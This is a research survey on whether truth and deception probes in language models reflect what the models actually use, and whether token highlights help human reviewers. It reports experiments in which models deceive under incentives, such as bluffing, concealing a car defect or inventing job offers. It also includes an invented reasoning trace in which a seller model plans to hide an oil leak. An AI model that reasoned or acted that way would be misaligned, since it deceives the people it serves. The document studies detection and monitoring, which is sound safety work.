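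*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports an experiment with a truth probe on 25 prompts where the language model Minerva-7B suppresses a correct answer. Projecting out the probe's direction restored none of the answers, whereas projecting out a direction tied to the false answer restored 11. Evidently, the probe's direction was not holding the correct answers back. But nobody refitted the probe afterwards, and its accuracy was only 0.77 to begin with, so the model may still have been using information about truth from other directions.

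### Interchanging a component between two inputs

Deletion gives the activation a value it may never have in ordinary use. An alternative is to borrow the value from another text. If h_A and h_B are activations at the same place in two inputs, researchers run the model on input A but replace h_A with

h*_A = h_A + (ŵ·h_B − ŵ·h_A)ŵ

The component along ŵ now comes from input B, and everything perpendicular to ŵ still comes from A. If the model uses the component along ŵ, its output should shift towards the output for B.

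Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, tested this with birth years in Llama-2-7B. Their prompts have the form "[name] was born in 19", so the next digit gives the decade. For instance, they took the component along a direction from the prompt about a person born in the 1980s and put it into the prompt about someone born in the 1920s. If the model uses that direction, its expected digit should move from 2 towards 8. The intervention loss is the average squared distance between the model's expected digit and the decade digit of the person the component came from.

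The experiment compared three directions. The first comes from an ordinary regression probe, which minimises only its prediction error. The second comes from a ridge probe, which also minimises a penalty of strength λ on large weights. The third comes from training on the interventions themselves.

| Direction | Prediction error | Intervention loss | Angle to the intervention-trained direction |
|---|---|---|---|
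| Regression without a penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Ridge regression | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| Trained on interventions | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

The most accurate probe had the least influence. Its loss of 13.7 is what one would get by leaving the model alone.

The explanation lies in how regression assigns weights. Emneby and colleagues split the activations into uncorrelated directions. For each one, the probe's weight is

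w = c / (σ² + λ/n)

where c is the direction's covariance with birth year in the sample, σ² is its variance and n is the number of examples. Birth year is rescaled to have a variance of 1. A direction with no real connection to birth year still has a small covariance by chance, typically about σ/√n. Without a penalty, its weight is therefore about 1/(σ√n), which grows as σ shrinks.

With their 8,000 names, a meaningless direction with a standard deviation of 0.01 would typically get a weight of about 1.1. A useful direction with a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with birth year would get a weight of only 0.5, so the probe would point mostly along the meaningless direction. With the penalty that worked best in their experiment, λ = 10,000, the useful direction's weight would fall to 0.22 and the meaningless one's to about 0.0001.

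This matters for highlight colours as well as interventions. A direction along which activations hardly vary barely changes any score by itself, but an activation in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 dimensions. If nearly all its directions were meaningless, their combined contribution to the training scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.7, almost as large as the variation in birth year. On new names, the unpenalised probe's error did rise from 0.05 to 0.38, while the ridge probe's stayed near 0.27. Testing on new data may not always reveal the problem. In a toy model that Emneby and colleagues also studied, the unpenalised probe predicted held-out data very well but had virtually no effect when they used it to intervene.

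Neither Jiang's study nor this one concerns falsity. The formula covers regression on continuous quantities, whereas most falsehood probes use logistic regression. The researchers chose the best penalty by looking at the interventions, and too strong a penalty made the direction worse again.

Regularisation does affect logistic truth probes, though. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) trained one on Gemma-2-9B with four regularisation settings, and its training accuracy stayed between 0.98 and 1.00. They used a sparse autoencoder to find the 30 features with the most weight in each version. Under the strongest penalty, the overlap with the unpenalised probe's top 30 was only 0.07, on a scale where 1 means the same features. They did not compare how the versions affect the model, but a developer who shows highlights from such a probe has chosen, perhaps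 without noticing, among versions that give weight to quite different features.

### Interventions on truth directions

Recognising false statements helps a language model predict what follows, because false statements tend to appear near other false statements. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer model on data with this pattern. The model first memorised individual facts and then learned to separate true from false statements linearly, which improved its predictions of later tokens. This shows how a truth direction could become useful, but not that large models use the directions that probes find.

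The classic test comes from Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*. They gave Llama-2 models two labelled examples, such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'" with the label FALSE, followed by a new statement of the same kind without a label. They then measured the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. Call this difference D. Next, they added a truth direction to the activations at the end of each false statement, scaled so that it would turn the average false statement into the average true one from the probe's perspective. The normalised effect is

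(D for false statements after the change − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

An effect of 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does genuine true ones. For the opposite test, they subtracted the direction from true statements. The directions came from other data than the Spanish words:

| Source of the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
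|---|---|---|---|---|
| City statements, difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| City statements, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Likely and unlikely text without facts, difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Some of the city statements were negated. The methods in the first two rows classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but their effects in the smaller model differed by a factor of about two. *MURANO* (2026), which presents software for such experiments, reports reproducing the smaller model's best result, with effects of 0.88 and 0.98.

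The direction in the last row complicates a simple reading of these results, because it separates probable from improbable text and has nothing to do with facts, but it made the 13B model treat many false statements as true. In the Spanish test statements, truth and probability correlate at 0.95, so part of the effect may come from the probability the model assigns to a statement.

Deletion also changes the answers of a model told to lie. Tiwari and colleagues instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer factual questions falsely and projected out the general truth direction, which separates true statements from false ones whether or not they are negated. The model changed its answer on 18.1% of statements, compared with 0.7% when they deleted 16 random features. Given Jiang's results, the 18.1% measures how sensitive the model is to this one direction, and the model could depend on truth much more than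 that.

The changes did not make the model more honest. In a related test, Tiwari and colleagues deleted 16 features that were closely aligned with the truth direction and had a strong influence on the output. Of the 90 answers that changed, 86 went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. A feature's alignment with the probe was a poor predictor of its influence on the answers. Deleting the 16 best-aligned features changed only 6.1% of answers, while deleting 16 features chosen for both their alignment and how strongly they fire changed 17.6%.

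These experiments all measure how a model judges a statement. In October 2026, Bajwa and Poesio also measured what it writes. In role-play, their strongest push towards deception made the model more likely to judge transcripts deceptive but did not make its own replies more deceptive. An equal push in the opposite direction also raised that likelihood, but only about a third as much. The two strongest pushes reduced the coherence of the model's replies to 4.1 and 3.0 out of 10, so some of the effect may come from disrupting the model.

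Here too, good detection did not predict a useful steering direction. The mean-pooled logistic regression probe detected lies very well in the T-shirt scenario and others like it, but pushing activations towards deception along the probe's direction made the model slightly less likely to call a transcript deceptive. All these tests started from honest examples, so they don't show whether subtracting a direction would make a lying model honest.

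*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) provides some evidence that deception directions can change what a model writes. The average deception score for fabricated answers was 6.2 without any intervention. Subtracting half a unit of any of four deception directions reduced it to between 1.0 and 2.3, with no loss of coherence, while six random directions gave scores from 4.5 to 7.0. At one and a half units, however, one of the four raised the score to 35.8, so the effect depends heavily on how much is subtracted.

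Other attempts found little effect on the output:

| Study | What the direction separates | Result of adding it |
|---|---|---|
| *Rift* (2026) | Lies from honest answers, with an AUROC of 0.93 | Incoherent text instead of plausible lies |
| Jayabahu | True values of the secret bit, perfectly | No consistent response to small pushes |
| *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) | Correct from incorrect answers | A few changes, much the same in both directions |
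| Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* | True from false across many domains | Slightly worse discrimination between right and wrong answers |

How researchers count successes can hide such a failure. *Rift* first counted the direction as making the model lie in 8 of 8 cases, because the model's answers no longer contained the correct word. Inspecting the answers showed that the model had replaced "Mercury" with "Harmony" and "Everest" with "Snowfall".

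An effect can be weak even if the model uses information about truth. One model that Jayabahu tested never gave rivals the true value even without a push, so the test could detect only an increase in truthful answers. According to *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, one direction can produce a refusal because refusals begin in much the same way, but a correct answer requires a specific fact that no general direction contains. The probe may also be too weak. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) studies directions for capitulation, where a model gives up its answer. Removing two directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect, even though the weaker one was statistically significant. Removing one with a score of 0.778 reduced the changed answers by 4.8 percentage points.

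Ying and colleagues suggest that a general truth direction may be a mixture of narrower ones, and that the model uses only the narrower ones. On factual questions in Llama-8B, most narrow directions raised the odds of the correct answer over a wrong one, but by an average of only about 5% (0.05 in log-probability). The general direction lowered those odds by about 7%.

Together, the interventions give good evidence that some truth directions affect how models judge simple factual statements. The evidence that they affect what models write is weaker and depends on the model, the direction and the size of the intervention. A probe's accuracy doesn't show whether its direction has either effect, so a developer who claims that the model uses that direction has to test the direction itself.

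### Swaps that work for the wrong reason

Even a successful swap can mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe an illusion in which the intervention creates a pathway that the model does not normally use. Their toy network takes a number x and computes three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

Let x be 1 for a false statement and 0 for a true one, and consider a model with three units. The first unit contains x, but no later part of the model uses it. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third carries x to the output. A probe that uses the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 detects falsity perfectly, because the first unit contains x.

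Now suppose someone replaces the true statement's component along v with the false statement's. The false statement has h = (1, 0, 1) and the true one has h = (0, 0, 0), and their components along v differ by 1/√2. The new activation is therefore (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the output is 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the network treats the true statement as false. This makes v appear to carry the network's judgement, but the third unit, which normally carries it, is still 0. The output changed because the swap used a difference in the first unit, which nothing reads, to set the second unit, which is normally 0, to 0.5.

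Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the roles in such a small network are partly a matter of convention, because rotating the hidden units would exchange them. They also found the effect in GPT-2, in a task where the model must choose the correct one of two names. They trained a direction inside one feed-forward block to reverse the model's preference, and swapping along it removed 46.7% of the preference for the correct name. When they left out the part of the direction that later layers cannot read, swapping removed 13.5%. Swapping the block's entire activation slightly strengthened the preference for the correct name, which is hard to explain if the block normally carries the information.

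The same check gave a better result for the sum that passes from layer to layer, which is what most falsehood probes read. Swapping along a trained direction there made the model favor the wrong name on average, though less strongly than it had favored the right one. This reversal remained when Makelov and colleagues removed the corresponding part of that direction, and they consider swaps at this point less prone to the illusion. For a falsity probe, researchers should still check that swapping the whole activation at least shifts the output the same way, and that the change travels through parts of the model that already respond differently to true and false statements.

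### A swap test for highlights

Most of these experiments change activations at the end of a statement or across a whole passage. A highlight implies something more specific, that the falsity is at the highlighted tokens and not at others. No published study has tested this by intervening on highlighted tokens, but the components needed for such a test exist.

The test starts with two versions of a statement that differ in one word, such as "The capital of France is London, according to the guide" and the same sentence with "Paris". The researcher inserts the false version as the model's own reply and then asks whether the reply was true. At a chosen set S of positions, the component along the probe direction is replaced by the one from the true version:

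hᵢ* = hᵢ(false) + [ŵ·hᵢ(true) − ŵ·hᵢ(false)]ŵ, for each i in S

This sets the probe's score at each of those tokens to its score in the true sentence. All other positions start with the activations they had. Let J be the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no" in the model's answer. The effect of the swap is

E(S) = [J(after the swap) − J(false)] / [J(true) − J(false)]

An effect of 1 means the model treats the false statement as if it were the true one. If the highlights mark information about falsity that the model uses, swapping the k most highlighted positions should have a larger effect than swapping k faintly highlighted positions or k random ones.

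The random baseline should include only tokens from "London" onwards. Every activation before "London" is identical in the two versions, so a swap at an earlier token such as "France" changes nothing, and a highlight on "London" would automatically beat it.

The swap usually changes activations more at the tokens the probe highlights, because the probe's scores differ most between the two versions there, and a larger change may have more effect at any token. To control for size, researchers could make equally large changes at tokens the probe doesn't highlight, and along random directions at the tokens it does. A swap from the equally false sentence about Madrid would show whether the probe direction carries the identity of the city. If it carries only falsity, this swap should hardly change the model's judgement.

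The hardest problem is that later tokens may already hold a copy of the error. Suppose the probe reads layer 12. By then, attention in the first 12 layers may have carried the error from "London" to the comma. A swap at "London" after layer 12 can influence the comma only through the layers above, so the copy that is already there remains. If the model bases its judgement on that copy, the swap at "London" will seem to fail. The invented effects below show three possibilities:

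| Positions swapped | Model relies on "London" | Model relies on the copy at the comma | Model does not use this direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "London" | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 |
| The comma | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| "guide" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "London" and every later token | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

In the middle case, a highlight on "London" fails the test even though the error may have entered the model's activations there. Swapping at every token from "London" onwards distinguishes this case from the one where the model doesn't use the direction. Repeating the test at several layers, with a probe for each, could then show when the information moves. A swap at "London" should also change the comma if it is made at a layer before the information is copied there.

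Marks and Tegmark found signs of such movement when they replaced whole activations, one position and layer at a time. They used the statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and a true version with Toronto instead of Chicago. In the 13B model, replacements changed the answer at the city's name, at the end of the statement (including its full stop), and at the position where the model answers. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the activations at the end of the statement store whether it is true. They did not compare these positions with a probe's highlights, and a whole activation contains information about which word is there, as well as any information about falsity.

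A swap can also fail because the probe reads too late a layer. Obeso and colleagues' hallucination probe for Llama-3.3-70B reads layer 76 of 80, which leaves only four layers in which a change at one token could reach the model's later answer. A failed swap would therefore be weak evidence about whether the highlight is faithful. Bajwa and Poesio's deception probes read layer 12 of 32, which leaves 20 layers. Bajwa and Poesio already ask the model for a yes-or-no judgement after changing the tokens of a transcript, so restricting the change to the highlighted tokens would be a small addition.

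### Whether a monitor needs causal use

Someone who only wants an alarm doesn't need the model to use what the probe reads. A thermometer on a computer's case is a good monitor of workload as long as heat and workload are correlated. Bajwa and Poesio similarly distinguish monitoring, which depends on how the model perceives a text, from intervention, which depends on changing what the model does. Ying and colleagues likewise conclude that general truth directions may be good enough for monitoring even if they are poor for steering.

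A probe may still last longer if it reads a direction that the model uses. If the model does not rely on the direction, further training could change what it carries without hurting performance, and the probe would stop working with no other sign of a problem. If the model does rely on it, the same change should cause errors unless other parts of the model adapt. This is a reason to prefer directions that the model uses, but none of the studies above tested whether probes on such directions last longer.

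Showing that a model uses a direction also doesn't show that the direction is an accurate detector. Marks and Tegmark's direction for likely text strongly changed how a model judged false statements, but as a truth detector it did worse than chance on some datasets. Highlights from that direction would reflect something the model uses but still mark the wrong words.

The amount of evidence needed for the colours should depend on what the reviewer is told they mean. If the reviewer is told "These words resemble past falsehoods", the probe only has to detect well on similar text. Saying "The model is treating these words as false" requires evidence that the signal affects the model's judgement at those tokens.

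## Do highlights fall where the falsehood arises?

Even if a model uses the information at the highlighted tokens, a reviewer may want to know whether the colour is in the right place. That depends on what the right place is. Suppose a model answers a question with "The capital of France is London, according to the guide". A highlight on that sentence could mark any of four places:

| Place | Meaning | In this sentence |
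|---|---|---|
| False word | The word that makes the sentence false | "London" |
| Decision point | Where the model becomes likely to state a falsehood | "London", or earlier if the model had already settled on it |
| Storage token | Where the activations hold the information that the statement is false | Perhaps the comma |
| Best reading position | Where a probe separates true from false most accurately | Perhaps "London", perhaps "guide" |

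The token-level probes described earlier were trained on labels marking false words, so their highlights should fall on those words regardless of where the model made its decision or stored the error.

The decision point depends partly on chance. Suppose that after "is" the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.7 and "London" 0.3, and a random draw picks "London". The chance of a false sentence jumps from 0.3 to 1 at that word, but no earlier activation could have revealed the result of the draw. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) compares correct and hallucinated answers that a model gave to the same prompt. Because the prompt was the same, the runs were identical until the first generated token, where they separated. Copying activations between runs corrupted a correct answer in 87.5% of cases but repaired a hallucinated one in only 33.3%, so an answer that starts out false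 seems hard to correct.

Other errors begin after the first token of the answer. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) studies cases where a model answered wrongly despite giving the correct answer substantial probability. In about 80% of these, the first token still fitted the correct answer and the model went wrong afterwards. The error can therefore begin in the middle of a name.

*First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (Snel and Oh, 2025) found that a model's uncertainty mostly reveals the first token of a hallucinated passage, but the model may not have gone wrong there. Gupta and Buscaldi found that a second model, reading the text afterwards, could locate the start of these passages as well as the model that wrote them, or better, even when the second model was smaller. The second model did not write the text, so accuracy at the first token is evidence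 about where the false words are, not where the first model went wrong.

### Falsehoods without a single false word

"The human heart has four" is neither true nor false until the next word. "Chambers" makes the sentence true, while "ventricles" makes it false because the heart has only two ventricles. An annotator who reads the finished false sentence might mark "four", since changing it to "two" would correct the mistake, but changing "ventricles" to "chambers" would also correct it.

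If someone else wrote both sentences, a probe cannot learn to highlight "four" in only the false one, because the activation there is identical in both. But if the model is writing the sentence, its activation at "four" may already reflect a plan to write "ventricles". A highlight on "four" could then be an early sign of the falsehood. Only a probe trained on the model's own writing would have a chance to learn this.

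Errors about how real things are related cause a similar problem. "Shakespeare wrote *Don Quixote*" names a real author and a real book, and replacing either would make it true. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that many factual errors have this form, with no invented entity to detect. Their labelling model sometimes marked a whole phrase instead, such as a fabricated detail about where someone lived. If a test accepts only one marked word and the annotator chose the book, a highlight on "Shakespeare" would count as wrong. A fairer test would list each minimal change that makes the sentence true and count the highlight as correct if its brightest token is part of any of them.

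In *MedHal-Loc*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) had three language models mark the errors in 40 medical hallucinations. The models agreed closely, with an average pairwise F1 of 0.87, but a human expert who checked 18 of the marked passages accepted only one. Most of the hallucinations had reversed a study's whole conclusion, so no part of the text was wrong by itself. Agreement between labelling models is therefore weak evidence that the labels are in the right place, which matters for probes trained on such labels.

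Because of this, Chen and colleagues built their main test from errors they had planted. They had a language model insert one error into each of 300 supported statements: a swapped entity, an altered relation, a wrong mechanism or an invented fact. They then checked how often the part of the text that a detector ranked as most suspicious overlapped the planted error. The four detectors work from text, not activations, and they divide it into pieces of different sizes. A whole sentence overlaps an error by luck more often than a short phrase does, so each detector needs its own random baseline:

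| What the detector marks | Overlap with the error | Overlap by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 81.4% | 68.7% |
| Clauses | 62.0% | 41.7% |
| Spans of words | 55.3% | about 18.8% |
| Extracted facts (two entities and their relation) | 39.3% | 36.0% |

The sentence detector has the highest raw score, but the span detector improves most on chance. The detector that extracts facts was no better than chance at locating hallucinations, within the margin of error, although it ranked second of five at deciding whether an answer contained one. A detector can therefore be good at detecting hallucinations but useless at locating them, as the mean probe described earlier was.

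The span detector found 66.7% of the altered relations and 64.3% of the swapped entities. Relation errors may be harder to locate in practice, because natural ones often lack the clean boundary of a planted one.

### Where probes read best and where models store information

An influential early study of location compared probes at different positions in an answer. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, defined the exact answer tokens as those whose change would alter whether the answer is correct. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", that is "Hartford". The table gives AUROCs for Mistral-7B-Instruct on trivia, on a test of gender bias called Winobias, and on mathematics:

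| Position of the probe | Trivia | Winobias | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |

Probes worked best at the false word, and about as well at the token just after the answer. This supports highlighting answer words, but Orgad and colleagues trained a separate probe for each position. Their results show where a dedicated probe is most accurate, not which tokens a single probe would highlight across a whole reply.

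At the end of the question, a probe could already predict errors fairly well, before the model had written anything that could be false. Orgad and colleagues suggest that the activation there reflects the model's general ability to answer the question. If so, a highlight there would indicate a hard question rather than a false statement.

Even when a highlight falls on the answer itself, the probe's evidence may have come from elsewhere. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in 12 models by blocking attention to the key words of each question. The probe's output changed for some answers but stayed the same for others, and for those it hardly changed even when they removed the whole question.

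Luo and colleagues then changed the subject of the question but left the correct answer unchanged. For example, "Columbia" is correct when the question asks for the capital of South Carolina but wrong when it asks about another state. This makes the answer false without changing the words that a highlight would mark. The probe's prediction changed much more often for the answers that had depended on the question. For the rest, a highlight would often stay pale even though the answer had become false. Those answers tended to be about lesser-known entities, where the model was also less accurate and a reviewer would most need the highlight.

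A model can store information at punctuation marks instead of at the meaningful words. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reports experiments on short stories about characters' moods. Replacing the information at the commas alone weakened the model's preference for the right answer by 37%, compared with 38% for the words before the commas. In a related test, reliance on full stops grew when irrelevant text came before the question. Full stops had 0.29 times the effect of the preceding phrases when the question came immediately, but 1.15 times the effect after 22 irrelevant tokens.

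That study concerned sentiment, but Marks and Tegmark noted the same tendency when they found signs of truth information at the end of statements. Ravfogel and colleagues showed that this information helps predict later words, which helps explain why models would carry it forward. A highlight on the full stop after "London" could therefore accurately mark stored information.

A misplaced highlight could also be an error in the probe. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that probes trained on the last token assigned confident labels to words such as "the", "city" and "of" before the statement had made any claim. The swap test described earlier could help distinguish storage from a probe error.

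### Planting evidence in a known place

Location tests are easier to interpret when researchers decide in advance what the system will rely on. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, did this for text classifiers. They invented new tokens, inserted them into copies of real film reviews and online comments, and gave each copy the label that its new tokens dictated. These copies enlarged each dataset by 20%. The rule came in three versions:

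- One token determines the label.
- One token determines the label, but only if another special token is present.
- Two tokens determine the label by their order.

Two checks confirmed that the classifiers used the planted rule. On new texts that all contained the rule, they were at least 99.7% accurate, while classifiers trained on the original data performed at chance. Any method that highlights what a classifier relied on should therefore highlight the planted tokens.

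Bastings and colleagues measured how many of the top-ranked tokens were planted, and how far down the ranking a reader must go to find all the planted tokens. The table gives the first measure for two methods on short film reviews. Both methods compute a gradient vector for each token. One takes the length of the gradient vector, and the other multiplies the gradient vector by the token's input vector.

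| Method | Classifier | One token | Token with another present | Order of two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | BERT | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient length | LSTM | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient times input | BERT | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Gradient times input | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |

Each method worked well on one classifier and poorly on the other. The second row shows that a method can succeed with a single token but not with two. These results come from single training runs, but the differences are large. The results suggest that a method for highlighting probe scores needs to be tested on the model where people will use it, including on falsehoods that depend on a combination of words.

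The closest equivalent for probes would be to plant a rare token in the replies labelled deceptive and train a probe on them. Developers would then know what the probe's classification depends on and could check whether the highlight falls on that token. Attention may carry information about the token to later words, so the highlight might fall on nearby words instead.

Planting a belief in a model would come closer to testing falsity. Researchers could invent several hundred countries and train two copies of a model on conflicting facts about them. One copy learns that the capital of Velmora is Tarn, and the other that it is Osk. For each country, a coin toss decides which copy learns which capital. As in the experiment by Bastings and colleagues, the researchers would first confirm that each copy answers questions about its own facts almost perfectly and that the original model can only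 guess.

Both copies would then read "The capital of Velmora is Osk, according to the guide", and each would have a probe trained on ordinary facts. If highlights reflect what a model treats as false, "Osk" should be bright in the first copy and pale in the second, and "Tarn" should show the reverse. A detector that sees only the text could not produce this pattern, because both copies read the same text. The coin toss rules out any general difference between the copies as an explanation for the pattern.

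No published study has tried this with token highlights. It would establish where the false word is, but not where the model decides on it or stores the false fact, and models might store recently learned facts differently from older ones. A simpler first step would be for Obeso and colleagues to run their probes on the Wikipedia passages in which they planted errors.

### Finding the decision by resampling

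Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, looked for when a model decides to deceive, which editing the text cannot show. They stopped a model partway through its written reasoning and let it continue many times. If few continuations from before a sentence end in deception but most from after it do, the model probably committed to deceiving at that sentence.

They built five settings in which deception pays but no instruction asks for it. The full state of each game or negotiation determines the label, so nobody has to judge whether a reply is deceptive:

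| Setting | The model's role | Counted as deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Bluff | Plays cards face down and announces their rank | The announced rank is wrong |
| Maze Guide | Directs an explorer and earns money per instruction | The move is not on a shortest path |
| Investment Advisor | Recommends products for commission | It recommends the product that is worst for the client and pays the most commission |
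| Car Sales | Answers a buyer's questions | It conceals a known defect |
| Offer Negotiation | Responds to a job offer | It invents a better offer from elsewhere |

Four reasoning models took part. For each model and setting, Merrill and Srivastava collected about 2,500 honest and 2,500 deceptive reasoning traces. They fixed the first k sentences of a trace, sampled 50 continuations, and calculated

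p(k) = deceptive continuations / 50

The change at sentence k is Δ(k) = p(k) − p(k−1), and a rise above 0.3 counts as a deceptive commitment. With 50 samples, the standard error of one rate is at most √(0.5 × 0.5/50), or 0.07, and the standard error of a difference between two rates is about 0.10, so the threshold is about three times the sampling error.

Testing every sentence would have taken too much computing time, so the researchers first searched for the point where deception became more likely than not. They then tested more sentences around the largest rise in that likelihood, for an average of 14 or 15 per trace. Even so, the work took about six weeks on about 24 graphics processors.

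In a separate check, rates from 50 samples differed from rates from 100 by 0.033 on average, and 94.4% of large jumps appeared within one sentence of the same place in both. These figures somewhat overstate the reliability, because the 50 samples were among the 100.

The share of deceptive traces with a jump varied greatly. The table also gives AUROCs for classifiers that predict from the model's internal state whether a sentence is a deceptive commitment. Merrill and Srivastava trained them on four settings and tested them on the fifth:

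| Model | Deceptive traces with a jump | Average position of the first jump | Activations | Attention | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 58.2% | 66.5% of the way through | 0.714 | 0.729 | 0.755 |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 40.6% | 58.4% | 0.705 | 0.641 | 0.701 |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 26.1% | 65.7% | 0.653 | 0.707 | 0.728 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16.0% | 57.3% | 0.645 | 0.673 | 0.708 |

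In most deceptive traces from three of the four models, no single sentence raised the deception rate by more than 0.3. The model may become deceptive gradually, or the incentive in the prompt may make deception likely from the start. In either case, highlighting only one sentence would misrepresent how the deception arose.

The attention features describe which parts of the text the model attends to at the end of each sentence, and how this changes from one sentence to the next. They worked better than activations in three of the four models. Classifiers using only word and phrase counts never exceeded 0.544, so the signal does not come from words that deceptive texts share. But a classifier that scores 0.755 still makes many errors, and these classifiers were more complex than the linear probes behind most highlights.

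Merrill and Srivastava also asked paid workers to read the reasoning in two tasks, each with 100 examples and five workers per example. In the first task, the workers predicted what the model would do. When the text stopped just before the commitment sentence, the majority predicted deception in 26.1% of examples and found the rest unclear. When the text included that sentence, the figure rose to 78.7%.

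In the second task, workers marked the earliest sentence where the decision became clear. In 34.2% of responses, they saw no clear decision. When the majority chose a sentence, their choice matched the automatic result 96.8% of the time. These checks show that the jumps make sense to readers, but that a careful reader can often find them without seeing the activations. A language model that reads only the text would therefore be a stronger baseline than word counts.

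Intervening on the models gives some evidence that the signal affects their output. Replacing the output of selected attention heads with their output from an honest continuation lowered the deceptive sentence's average probability per token by 31% to 77% in settings not used to choose the heads. In one model, a brief push towards honesty reduced deception from 63.0% to 51.9%.

In Maze Guide, a poor move is labelled deception even if the model has simply misread the map. All five settings are stylised. The method also locates whole sentences in the model's reasoning, whereas highlights mark tokens, usually in the reply.

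### Scoring highlights against the jumps

Nobody has yet compared probe highlights with these commitment sentences, but the released data would allow it. The simplest score is the share of traces in which the most strongly highlighted sentence is the commitment sentence. Long sentences are more likely to contain a strongly highlighted token by chance, so the random baseline should account for length, as it does in Chen and colleagues' medical test.

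Tests of where a jump falls also need a baseline, because jumps tend to come late. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) used resampling to find the step after which a mathematical solution could no longer be corrected. No single probe beat a rule that guesses a late step from the solution's length alone. A probe trained specifically to find the step failed in each of 10 runs, although an average of five such probes beat the rule in one of two versions. Another probe, trained to predict whether the final answer was right, had an AUROC of 0.81, so here too detecting a failure was much easier than locating it.

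Part of that failure may be unavoidable. Subhnil and colleagues define the failing step using the best chance of success at any later point in the solution, and a probe reading only the earlier text may lack the information to determine that chance. Merrill and Srivastava's rates are a fairer target because they depend only on the model and the text so far.

An evaluation should also compare the probe's score with the deception rate, and changes in the score with changes in the rate. The deception rate stays high after a model commits to deceiving, so a probe that tracked it perfectly would highlight everything from that sentence on. The probe's largest increase would fall where the rate jumps, but its brightest token could come much later. In honest traces, the probe's score should fall when the rate drops sharply.

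To find which token in a commitment sentence makes the commitment, researchers could use the method from *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024). It tries the likely alternatives at each token, samples continuations from each, and weights the outcomes by the alternatives' probabilities. A token is a fork if replacing it would lead to a very different outcome. Applying the method only within sentences that already show a jump would keep the amount of sampling manageable.

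Suppose the comparison fails and the highlight misses the jump. In this invented example from a car sale, the seller knows about an oil leak:

| Text | Deception rate | Change | Highest falsity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The buyer is asking about the leak." | 0.30 | 0 | −1.0 |
| "If I mention it, I may lose the sale." | 0.44 | +0.14 | 0.5 |
| "So I'll say I've seen nothing." | 0.92 | +0.48 | 1.0 |
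| "I should sound relaxed." | 0.94 | +0.02 | 0.5 |
| Reply: "I haven't seen any oil spots." | 1.00 | +0.06 | 5.0 |

The jump occurs at the third sentence, while the brightest highlight is in the reply. Both locations are correct, because the third sentence honestly states a plan and only the reply is false. A probe for falsity should mark the reply, but a probe for the intention to deceive might mark the plan. If the model stored the result at the full stop after the plan, a swap test would identify that full stop instead.

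If the developer had told reviewers that the colour shows where the model decided to lie, the mismatch would be evidence against that claim, though not against the more modest claim that the colour marks false words. A match would not prove the highlight faithful, since the paid workers found the same sentences by reading. A bad result on the planted capitals would be harder to explain away. If "Osk" looked equally red in the copy that had learned it as the right answer, the highlight would be wrong about what that model treats as false.

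## Do highlights help those who review a model's output?

A highlight can be wrong about what a model treats as false and still direct a reviewer to the sentence that needs checking. The pragmatic argument is that overseers need nothing more, so a highlight should be judged by whether reviewers catch more falsehoods with it than without it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, applies a similar standard to the whole field. It describes the team's shift from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to methods that directly solve safety problems.

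Highlights could help reviewers find many more unsupported entities. By the earlier estimate, a linear probe would flag 19 entities in an average Gemma reply, and 15 of them would be unsupported. A reviewer who checked 19 entities at random would find only about 7.

But highlights also affect how carefully a reviewer reads everything else. Let u be the share of falsehoods that a reviewer finds by reading normally, h the share that the highlights mark, and f how often the reviewer looks only at the highlights. The reviewer then finds this share of the falsehoods:

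f·h + (1 − f)·u

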